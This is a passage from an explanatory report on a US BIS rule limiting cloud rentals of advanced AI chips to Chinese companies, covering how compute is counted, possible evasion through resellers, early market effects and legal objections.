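A company should not be able to avoid the rule by splitting its rental across many small accounts at one data centre. BIS counts computing power that a data centre provides indirectly as well as directly, so if Tencent rented 100 H100s through each of ten resellers, BIS would count 1,000 chips. But it would be hard to prove that the provider knew Tencent was behind all ten accounts. If each reseller hid its customer well, the provider might reasonably have believed it was serving ten unrelated businesses.

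It is less clear whether the rule counts the accounts of unrelated Chinese companies together. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes describes computing power provided to "an entity" and sometimes to "companies". Wiley's summary uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster's uses the plural.

If the threshold applies to each customer separately, AWS could serve any number of accounts as small as Shenzhen University's without a licence. If it applies to customers' combined use, 95 Chinese universities using one H100 server each at the same time would exceed it.

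Morrison Foerster lists how BIS adds up computing power as one of the key issues for companies to comment on. It also suggests that providers with several sites consider separating Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's. Until BIS settles how it will count, providers are safer adding together the computing power used by all their Chinese customers.

A company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange results quickly, but it would work for separate experiments or for running finished models. Contracts with ten providers would also cost more to manage and might look suspicious.

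### The first effects

Before the rule came out, Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners to rent no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese companies. The rule is much stricter for large providers. Under Nvidia's limit, a partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the rule's threshold. Nvidia's limit is stricter for partners with fewer than about 1,550 H100s.

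Around this time, banks also paused work on the $480 million loan for Aolani's chips, and Tencent's president told investors that computing power had become scarcer overseas. The timing makes it hard to separate the rule's effect from those of the Megaspeed scandal and Oracle's cancellation. The best evidence of a direct effect is a Reuters report of 2 December, whose sources gave the rule as one reason ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives.

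Governments in South-East Asia also have a reason to enforce the rule. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to Stan.

### The objections

The rule's claims about past rentals, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable, could harm providers more than any other part of it. If BIS treated some earlier deployments as violations, a provider could be penalized for rentals it had good reason to think were lawful.

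BIS could argue from the older headquarters test, which covers chips "destined for entities headquartered in" China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). If a provider bought servers specifically for ByteDance and rented all of them to it for most of their useful life, BIS could say the chips were really destined for ByteDance.

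The argument that the old rules did not cover these rentals is stronger. The provider received and kept the chips, and for 17 years the published position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS also describes section 744.24 as a "new control" and a "logical extension of existing controls", which would not have been needed if the old rules already covered these rentals.

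Another objection is commercial. Before he resigned, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump to keep export controls loose, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals, according to TechSpot. The changes to the 2027 budgets partly support this argument, because the money is going to Chinese suppliers. But those suppliers are short of chips, so the customers will probably get less computing power for at least a while, which was the purpose of the rule.

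Companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027. That leaves BIS 29 days to change or clarify the rule before providers with existing Chinese customers need licences.
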